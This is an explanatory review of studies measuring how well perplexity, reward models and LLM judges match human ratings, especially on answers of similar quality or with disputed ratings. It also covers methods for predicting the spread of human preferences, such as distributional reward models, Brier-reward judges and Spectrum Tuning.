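The scores came from three kinds of model:

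- 56 language models, through the perplexity of each answer given its prompt. Jiang and colleagues reversed the sign, so that more predictable text scored higher.
- Six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark for such models.
- Four LLM judges, which were really GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with instructions on either overall quality or helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. To show the judges the format, the overall instructions included a pun about cats, "I'm feline good about this!", with a score of 5.

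Jiang and colleagues correlated each model's scores for single answers with the average human ratings. For pairs of answers, they correlated the difference between a model's two scores with the difference in human ratings.

They then repeated the calculation on subsets. To find individual answers of similar quality, they removed those with unusually high or low averages using Tukey's fences, a standard outlier rule that keeps values between Q₁ − k × IQR and Q₃ + k × IQR. Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data, and IQR is the distance between them. If Q₁ were 3.2, Q₃ were 4.0 and k were 0.5, the rule would keep averages from 2.8 to 4.4. They lowered k from 3 to 0.5, the strictest setting, which kept 598 of the 750 answers.

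The similarity subsets for pairs contained the 60% to 95% that most raters had called similar. The disagreement subsets contained either the 2% to 16% of single answers with the highest entropy or the 60% to 95% of pairs with the highest disagreement score.

### The correlations

The next table shows results for single answers. The disagreement columns cover the 16% of answers with the highest entropy (about 120 answers) and the top 10% (about 75). Tülu 3 8B RM and Skywork v0.2 are reward models.

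| Scorer | All 750 | Similar quality (598) | Entropy, top 16% | Entropy, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Qwen3 32B | 0.367 | 0.271 | 0.198 | 0.021 |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | 0.462 | 0.351 | 0.323 | 0.202 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 0.386 | 0.239 | 0.353 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.434 | 0.277 | 0.367 | 0.380 |
| GPT-4o, helpful, harmless and honest | 0.331 | 0.181 | 0.308 | 0.335 |

Every scorer in the table does worse on the answers of similar quality. On the answers with the highest entropy, perplexity loses almost all its correlation with human ratings, while GPT-4o loses little or none at these two cut-offs.

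Its correlation drops in the smallest subsets, but those results are very uncertain. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.23 for a correlation based on 75 answers, and about ±0.5 for the top 2%, which contains only 15 answers.

For pairs, the table uses larger subsets, made up of the 65% of pairs (325) that raters most often called similar or that had the highest disagreement scores. INF-ORM is another reward model.

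| Scorer | All 500 pairs | Most similar | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.431 | 0.277 | 0.271 |
| Perplexity, Tülu 3 70B | 0.463 | 0.360 | 0.319 |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.169 |
| INF-ORM | 0.246 | 0.157 | 0.108 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.239 | 0.204 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4o, helpful, harmless and honest | 0.167 | 0.147 | 0.024 |

In the strictest disagreement subset, which keeps 60% of the pairs, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B falls further, to 0.250. GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern from the one for single answers. Its scores still correlate fairly well with human ratings on pairs that raters called similar, but have almost no correlation with them on pairs where the vote was close.

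Even on the full set, none of the scorers matches human ratings closely. GPT-4o's scores have a correlation of 0.434 with the average ratings, so they account for about 19% of the variation (0.434² ≈ 0.19). On pairs, perplexity beats five of the six reward models by a wide margin, even though reward models are built to predict such preferences. This may be because the pool includes answers by very small models, whose garbled text is both unpredictable and unpopular. Perplexity could do well by separating this text from the rest, even if it can't help choose between two good metaphors.

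It is also unclear whether the correlations are Spearman's or Pearson's. The captions of the result tables name Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the order of the values, but the description of the method names Pearson's, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line. A few answers with extreme perplexity could change Pearson's coefficient considerably but would have much less effect on Spearman's.

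### Other ways to choose the subsets

The selection by Tukey's fences appears to draw on the answers to all 50 prompts at once. A joke and an essay with similar average ratings can therefore both be in the subset, although nobody would choose between them. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues also selected answers separately for each prompt. In one version, they removed outliers and then kept the group of answers with the closest average ratings. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of scorer.

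| Selection | Share kept (%) | Perplexity | Reward models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 100 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Within each prompt | 80 | 0.365 | 0.316 | 0.268 |
| Within each prompt | 60 | 0.412 | 0.312 | 0.248 |
| Within each prompt | 40 | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| Across all prompts | 80 | 0.247 | 0.183 | 0.157 |
| Across all prompts | 60 | 0.242 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
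| Across all prompts | 40 | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |

Jiang and colleagues' findings are consistent across methods, as they describe them, only for the selections across all prompts. For the selections within prompts, the judges' correlation with human ratings still declines clearly, but that of reward models declines little, and that of perplexity barely declines or even improves.

The difference probably comes from how the answers are combined. Both versions start from the same full-set figures, so the researchers seem to have selected answers within each prompt and then pooled them for a single correlation. Some prompts have better answers than others, and pooling keeps those differences. If the researchers did pool the answers, neither version tests whether a scorer can rank the alternative answers to one prompt. Testing that would require calculating the correlation for each prompt and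 averaging the results.

The results also depend on how disagreement is measured. When it is measured as the share of people who did not choose the most common rating, reward models' average correlation with human ratings rises from 0.330 on all answers to 0.363 on the 120 most disputed and 0.378 on the 30 most disputed. When it is measured with a version of Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, the judges' correlation is 0.316 on the 30 most disputed answers, slightly higher than on all answers.

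Two of the other measures show how unstable the results on small subsets are. Gini impurity is the chance that two random ratings of an answer differ, and pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave different ratings. With 25 ratings per answer, the two measures differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all answers in the same order. Yet the correlation for perplexity on the 30 most disputed answers is −0.108 with one measure and 0.038 with the other. This is probably because several answers tied for the last of the 30 places and the two calculations broke the ties differently. Swapping a few answers was apparently enough to change the correlation by about 0.15.

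### How a narrower range lowers a correlation

The main alternative explanation is restriction of range. A thermometer with an error of one degree will track the seasons almost perfectly but may seem useless over an afternoon when the temperature barely changes, even though it is just as accurate.

The same effect can be worked out for a scorer. None of the papers contains this calculation, and its numbers are only illustrative. Let an answer's true quality be the average rating it would get from a very large number of people, and let V be the variance of true quality across answers. The average of 25 ratings differs from true quality by chance. If individual ratings of an answer have a variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 1/25 = 0.04. Suppose the scorer's own errors have a variance of 0.25 and are unrelated to the raters' errors. The correlation between scores and average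 ratings is then

r = V / √((V + 0.25) × (V + 0.04))

With V = 0.25, the correlation is

0.25 / √(0.50 × 0.29) ≈ 0.66

With V = 0.04, it is

0.04 / √(0.29 × 0.08) ≈ 0.26

The scorer makes errors of the same size in both cases. Its correlation falls by more than half only because the answers have become more alike in quality.

Even a scorer with no errors of its own would reach a correlation of only 0.93 in the wide range and 0.71 in the narrow one, because the average of 25 ratings is itself uncertain. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) makes the general point that noise in human labels keeps even an ideal measure's correlation below 1. It also warns that outliers, which Tukey's fences remove, can inflate Pearson's coefficient.

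Disagreement among raters makes the average rating noisier. If each answer's ratings split into two camps, as in the love-or-hate example, their variance is 3.84 and the error variance of the average rises to about 0.15. With V still at 0.25, the scorer's correlation would fall from 0.66 to 0.56, again without any change in the scorer.

A narrow range of scores can also affect correlations with human ratings in other fields. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) tested two established measures of speech quality on recordings that people had rated. When the recordings were divided into two or four bands by average rating, the correlations within a band differed significantly from those for the whole set. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that ROUGE-1, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary, has a near-zero correlation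 with human judgement among systems with very close scores. People also find it hard to rank systems of similar quality.

### How much of the fall this could explain

A standard formula predicts how much a correlation should fall when someone keeps only answers in a narrower range of human ratings:

r_narrow = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

r is the correlation on the full set, and u is the standard deviation of the human averages in the subset divided by their standard deviation in the full set. The formula assumes that scores and ratings are linearly related and that the size of the scorer's errors stays the same.

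The strictest Tukey subset keeps 598 of 750 answers, or about 80%. If the average ratings follow a bell curve and the subset is its middle 80%, u is about 0.66. For GPT-4o's overall scores, the formula gives

0.434 × 0.66 / √(1 − 0.188 + 0.188 × 0.44) ≈ 0.30

The table compares such predictions, which Jiang and colleagues did not make, with the correlations they reported.

| Scorer | Predicted from the narrower range | Reported |
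|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Qwen3 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, helpful, harmless and honest | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Some of the reported figures are above the predictions and others are below, but all are within 0.05, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.08 for 598 answers. The narrower range could therefore explain the whole drop in correlation on answers of similar quality, and this test gives little reason to think that the scorers judge those answers less well. The calculation is approximate because the ratings may not follow a bell curve and the reported figures may be Spearman correlations. Anyone with the published ratings could replace the assumed value of u with the real one.

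The formula also applies to the pairs with the most disagreement, because selecting by disagreement score removes the pairs with the most one-sided votes. If the gaps between the two camps follow a bell curve around zero, keeping 60% of the pairs gives u ≈ 0.46. The formula then predicts a correlation of about 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, slightly below the reported 0.250, so the narrower range would be enough to produce the apparent decline from 0.431.

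GPT-4o and the reward model Tülu 3 8B RM both do worse than predicted on these pairs. For the 65% with the most disagreement, the formula predicts about 0.12 for GPT-4o's overall scores, but the reported value is 0.032. For Tülu 3 8B RM, it predicts 0.22, but the result is 0.169. Both gaps are within the margin of error, about 0.11 for 325 pairs. They might reflect real difficulty with close votes, but several small shortfalls in the same direction are not independent evidence, because all the scorers are compared with the same human votes on the same pairs.

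The high-entropy answers are harder to assess because the exact range of their average human ratings is unknown. Comparing scorers on the same answers helps, since a narrow range and noisy ratings affect all of them. On the 75 answers with the highest entropy, the correlation with human ratings falls from 0.367 to 0.021 for Qwen3 32B's perplexity, but only from 0.434 to 0.380 for GPT-4o's overall scores. A narrower range alone should have lowered both by similar proportions, so perplexity may be a particularly poor guide to disputed answers. The other language models show much the same pattern, but they probably give low perplexity to the same texts, so 56 of them provide much less evidence than 56 unrelated tests would.

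### Controls that could settle the question

Researchers could control for the spread of average ratings by comparing the 120 most disputed answers, those with the highest entropy, with repeated samples of 120 low-entropy answers that have a matching set of averages. If the scorers still did worse on the disputed answers, the spread could not be the reason. Very few low-entropy answers may have averages near 3, though, so good matches could be scarce. Disputed answers also have noisier averages, which would need a separate correction.

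As another control, researchers could randomly split the 25 raters for each answer into groups of 12 and 13, then correlate the two groups' average ratings across answers. With the same illustrative numbers, the correlation would be about 0.76 when true quality has a variance of 0.25 and 0.33 when it has a variance of 0.04. If the correlation between the two groups fell as sharply as the correlation between people and a model, the fall would reflect the answers and the ratings rather than the model.

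The closest published work is *Beyond correlation* (2024), whose title nearly matches that of the speech-quality study. It compares human and machine agreement in the same way but on other data, using LLM judges and other automatic raters. It groups items by how many human labels match the majority or median label, then compares human–human with human–machine correlation in each group. The machine's correlation with people appears to improve as people become more certain, but the gap between the two correlations becomes more apparent when human agreement is high. The same pattern appeared with three language models on subsets of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another.

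The paper explains why uncertain items can hide a weak scorer. If two people disagree about a label, a third label chosen at random can't match them any less than they match each other. If they agree, a random label stands out as wrong. On this view, a model's shortcomings are easier to find among answers that people agree about, but Jiang and colleagues looked for them among disputed answers.

That result may not carry over to open-ended prompts. The question of whether one sentence follows from another usually has a best answer, and some disagreement about it comes from mistakes or ambiguous wording. But people can disagree about a joke without anyone being mistaken. No published study appears to have applied either control to the Infinity-Chat ratings.

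A low correlation could also mean that the model and the raters are scoring different qualities. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) makes this point about automatic measures in general. In the Infinity-Chat test, the raters judged overall quality. GPT-4o's correlation with them on all single answers was 0.434 when it was instructed to score overall quality, but 0.331 when it was instructed to score helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Changing the instructions alone made a difference of about 0.10, which is larger than several of the drops in correlation from the full set to the high-entropy answers.

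### What an average rating can and cannot test

Jiang and colleagues believe that current reward models are not trained to give similar scores to answers that people like about equally. They used the average rating to represent the shared judgement that a good reward model should reflect.

This is a reasonable standard, but correlation is a poor test of it. The concern is that equally good answers get very different scores, and correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores. The next table gives an invented example with three answers of nearly equal quality.

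| | Human average | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 3.5 | 3.61 | 1 |
| Second answer | 3.6 | 3.60 | 3 |
| Third answer | 3.7 | 3.60 | 5 |
| Correlation with human average | | −0.87 | 1.00 |

Scorer A treats the three answers as almost equal, which is what Jiang and colleagues want. Scorer B exaggerates tiny differences and would push training strongly towards the third answer. But the correlation is perfect for B and strongly negative for A. A more direct test would take answers with similar average human ratings and compare the spread of a model's scores for them with the spread of its scores for all answers. The published tables give only correlations, so they can't confirm that reward models exaggerate differences between equally good answers.

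Averaging also removes the disagreement. The love-or-hate answer averages 3.00, the same as an answer that all 25 people rate 3, so a scorer could match both averages perfectly without any information about the split. A model could also detect that an answer divides people and still misjudge its average. The correlations therefore measure how well a model predicts the average rating of disputed answers, but they can't show whether it detects the disagreement.

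The abstract of *Artificial Hivemind* describes poorer calibration on answers that elicit different individual preferences "despite maintaining comparable overall quality". But the main tests examine similar quality and disagreement separately, so none selects answers that meet both conditions. The high-entropy answers come closest because their average ratings must lie near the middle of the scale, but this also makes their correlations especially vulnerable to restriction of range.

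The dataset allows a better test because it contains 25 separate ratings for each answer as well as the average. For this test, a model would need to produce more than one number per answer, for example by predicting what share of people would choose each rating.

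## Predicting the spread of human ratings instead of the average

As the love-or-hate example showed, an average rating can be the same whether people are divided or indifferent. This matters when a chatbot is choosing between two metaphors for time. If everyone finds them equally good, it can offer either one. If half its users strongly prefer the first and half the second, either choice will disappoint half of them, so it might do better to offer both.

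### How a standard reward model treats split votes

Most reward models that learn from pairs of answers use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

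The usual procedure pools everyone's votes and fits one score per answer, even though each person may value the answers differently (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, 2026). According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), researchers typically attribute variation in people's choices to mistakes.

Suppose six of ten people prefer response A to response B. If training uses all ten votes, the best fit for this pair is a 60% probability that A is preferred, or a score difference of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But developers often keep only the majority's choice. The label is then the same as if all ten people had chosen A, so training increases the difference until other examples or the limits on training stop it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) avoids this by using the share of votes as the label.

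Vote shares still don't record how strongly people prefer one option. Suppose the six people who prefer A rate it 4 and B 3, while the other four rate A 1 and B 5. B has the higher average rating, 3.8 compared with 2.8, but A wins the vote and gets the higher Bradley-Terry score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that when people have different hidden preferences, Bradley-Terry training amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

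### Disagreement in preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets of paired chatbot answers that record each person's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four judgements each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

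The researchers labelled the causes by hand in a sample of these pairs. The table lists the main causes, and a pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in the answers | 14 | 24 |

One prompt was a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, so people could reasonably disagree about which was better.

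Reward models largely failed to distinguish pairs of answers that divided people from pairs with an agreed winner. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on aggregated ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when people agreed on the better one. The average gap was 1.34 when people had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most people called the pair a tie. Results were similar for an LLM judge on MultiPref, which picked a winner in 76.0% of strongly disputed pairs, 73.1% of pairs with an agreed winner and 42.6% of agreed ties.

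Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict the spread of human ratings. One version gives each answer a mean and a variance, and uses them to estimate how likely people are to call two answers a tie or to prefer one slightly or strongly. Another predicts what share of people would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and flags the answer as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

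The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well each model finds strongly disputed pairs. It is the chance that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models that predict a single score reached only 0.40 to 0.49. The version that predicts a mean and variance reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the version that predicts rating shares reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Predicting a spread helps, but even the best of these models would often rank an agreed pair as more divisive than a disputed one.

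A mean and a variance describe a bell curve, which has only one peak. For an answer that people either love or hate, the curve peaks in the middle, at 3, a rating that almost nobody gave. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one possible score. Repeating the process gives a set of scores whose distribution can have several peaks. They report that the predicted scores formed more separate peaks as human disagreement grew.

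### Training a judge to predict the vote

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained LLM judges to predict how a population would vote. For a prompt with answers A and B, the target p* is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population prefers B. The judge writes its estimate, p, as a number between 0 and 1. This estimate can differ for every pair, so the estimates don't have to fit a single score per answer.

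The researchers compared two training methods, each with 50,000 votes:

- Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. If seven votes went to B, the judge learned to write 0.7.
- Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The judge wrote p and received a reward that depended on the vote y, which was 1 for B and 0 for A.

The more successful of two rewards uses the Brier score, the squared error of a probability:

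reward = 1 − (p − y)²

A single vote cannot reveal a 70–30 split, but over many votes this reward still favours the right estimate. If 70% of people prefer B, writing 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 on average. Writing 1 earns 0.70, and writing 0.5 earns 0.75. In general, the expected reward is

1 − (p − p*)² − p*(1 − p*)

The last term does not depend on p, so the reward is highest when p equals p*. The other reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the actual vote. It has the same optimum, apart from a cap on extreme probabilities, but penalizes confident mistakes much more.

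Gemini 2.5 Flash cast these votes, rather than people. It played seven kinds of rater, such as a safety advocate, a rater who prefers brevity, and an everyday user with four times the weight of the others. The judges therefore learned to match one model's simulation of how people disagree, and real people may disagree differently.

Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 pairs with ten such votes each. Mean squared error compares p with the share of votes for B. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

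ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in band b and N is the total. A prediction counts as accurate if it matches the majority, which makes ECE a poor test of predicted vote shares. Suppose 70% of people prefer B in every pair and a judge always predicts that 70% do. Its confidence is 70%, but its accuracy is 100% because it always picks the majority's choice. Its ECE is therefore 0.30, even though every predicted share is exactly right and its mean squared error is 0.

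| Judge | Mean squared error | ECE | Agreement with majority (%) | Same verdict after swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 0.126 | 0.118 | 77.7 | 73.0 |
| Gemma, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Gemma, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.182 | 0.185 | 67.2 | 49.6 |
| Qwen, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0 | 64.9 |
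| Qwen, fine-tuning | 0.114 | 0.134 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen, Brier reward | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8 | 90.1 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both models. But on Gemma, temperature scaling, which only divides the judge's raw scores for "A" and "B" by one fitted number, did better than fine-tuning and had the lowest ECE. Even the best judge had a squared error of 0.076, which means it was typically off by about 28 percentage points. Chance variation in a ten-vote share accounts for at most 0.025 of that error, or about a third.

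Li and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to its ten times larger set of prompts. In support of this, a Qwen judge did worse when they used the Brier reward on the smaller set, which had ten votes per prompt.

The last column of the table concerns position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When the two answers were swapped, untrained Qwen kept its verdict in about half of the pairs, compared with 90% after training with the Brier reward. The training data included every pair in both orders, which probably explains some of the improvement.

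In a test on about 1,000 items with three human judgements each, the Gemma judge with the Brier reward matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. The test counted only majorities, so it does not show whether the judge can predict how people's votes divide.

### Whether models can tell where people disagree

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, did use human votes. They gave models the instructions that human raters had probably followed, and asked what share of people would apply a given label. The tasks were to detect hate speech, recognize emotions and choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. They combined models of five sizes with different ways of prompting, for 60 set-ups in total.

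If a model predicts a vote share p, the predicted variance of the votes is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. The table shows how strongly this predicted variance correlated with the variance of the human votes. The last column gives the result for the better of two small models that the researchers fine-tuned on human vote shares.

| Task | Best prompted model | Best fine-tuned small model |
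|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Human labels helped on four of the five tasks. They did not help on chatbot preferences, the task closest to scoring open-ended answers, where even the best prompted model could only weakly predict which pairs would divide people.

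Ni and colleagues also measured the average gap between predicted and actual shares on items with strong disagreement. For chatbot preferences, the gap was 0.094 for one small fine-tuned model and 0.180 for the best prompted model. But the minority's share on these items was always between a third and a half, so a model that always predicted 0.5 would be off by at most 0.167. The small model may have done well by predicting shares near 0.5, since it barely distinguished pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

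Reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on the strongly disputed items. The researchers read a sample of the output and found that the reasoning models mostly treated the instructions as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models took people's different backgrounds into account. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem.

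Later studies also found that disputed items are difficult for models. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, predicted the variance of ratings of offensive language with moderate success, but their models often underestimated the extent to which people held opposing views. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the agreement of 13 models with a human coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on the divisive texts, so unstable answers might be an easy way to flag disagreement.

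People match each other less on disputed items too. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) grouped conversation turns by how much five people agreed about them. When all five agreed, an LLM judge scored 0.63 and people scored 1.00. When only a plurality agreed, the judge scored 0.34 and people scored 0.47, so the gap between them narrowed from 0.37 to 0.13.

### Training a model to match a range of answers

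A model can predict disagreement without giving more varied answers itself. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained language models to give different answers, with a target for how common each one should be. Methods that reward variety make answers differ more but have no such target.

Each training example contains a description of a task, followed by several outputs in random order. The outputs might be one person's survey answers, poems in a particular form or random draws from a probability distribution. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. If 60% of the outputs are "yes" and 40% are "no", its loss is lowest when it gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Training on the later outputs also teaches it to adjust its predictions based on the earlier ones, for example to match one person's opinions after seeing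 a few of their answers.

The training and test data cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on sources left out of training. They compared the models' predicted distributions with people's answers using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On questions from international opinion surveys, the divergence was 0.270 for the standard post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B, 0.094 for the base model and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. Across three models and seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Much of its advantage over ordinary chat models therefore comes from starting with a base model.

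The gain in usable variety was larger. On 22 tasks where a program could check the answers, the researchers gave each model only a description of the task and collected 100 answers. The standard version of Gemma gave an average of 6.2 different valid answers, and the Spectrum-Tuned version gave 40.5.

On 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat, models tuned with the method did not differ significantly from the base model. Many of these prompts set requirements such as "In five words", which the tuned models often ignored. The tuned models also did worse than standard post-trained models on general tests, so the method does not yet produce a good everyday chatbot.

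### The range of answers and the range of people

A method that learns from preferences also needs answers that let people express them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 models. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers to express contrasting values or a balance between those values, and the fourth was a standard answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

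The analysis placed people and models on two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to individual self-expression. People's preferences spread widely around the middle in every country. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, a region that contained only 41% of people's scores.

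The method probably exaggerates the difference in spread between people and models. People chose from answers designed to differ, while the models wrote freely. Each person's score also comes from fewer prompts than each model's, so chance spreads the human scores more. But chance cannot easily explain why all 21 models lean in the same direction.

When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized security. People who wanted such answers often had none to choose. Asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models to favour particular values. Models trained on answers written together beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while those trained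 on separately written answers stayed close to chance. A GPT-4o judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so this test shows what the models could learn from the data but not how satisfied people would be.

The team used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can use these prompts to study how people's opinions differ.

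### Cost, careless ratings and individual users

Repeated human judgements are expensive. Community Alignment paid its annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Training with the Brier reward costs less because it needs only one vote per pair, but testing a predicted split still takes many votes. If opinion is evenly divided, the measured share has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten votes and 10 points with 25.

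Some disagreement is also not worth reproducing, because a model that matches the spread of ratings will learn the effects of raters' carelessness along with their differences in taste. Ni and colleagues tried to limit this by requiring at least two dissenters for their strongly disputed items. For ambiguous prompts, which contributed to about a fifth of the disputes in *Diverging Preferences*, the model could instead ask what the user means. Yet the LLM judge in that study gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

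A model can match the spread of preferences in a population and still give many people a response they don't want. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one. A model that gives short answers 60% of the time, regardless of who is asking, satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of requests. Always giving the short answer would satisfy 60%, but the other 40% of people would never get the long answer they want. A model with access to each person's preference could satisfy everyone.

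*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes low-rank reward modelling, a way to learn individual preferences. It learns a few basic patterns of preference from many people and represents each new person as a combination of them, which takes much less data than training a separate reward model for each person. Predicting one person's choices is still difficult. After seeing one to three of a person's earlier choices between chatbot answers, the models trained with Spectrum Tuning predicted the next choice correctly 39% to 51% of the time, compared with 40% to 46% for standard post-trained models.
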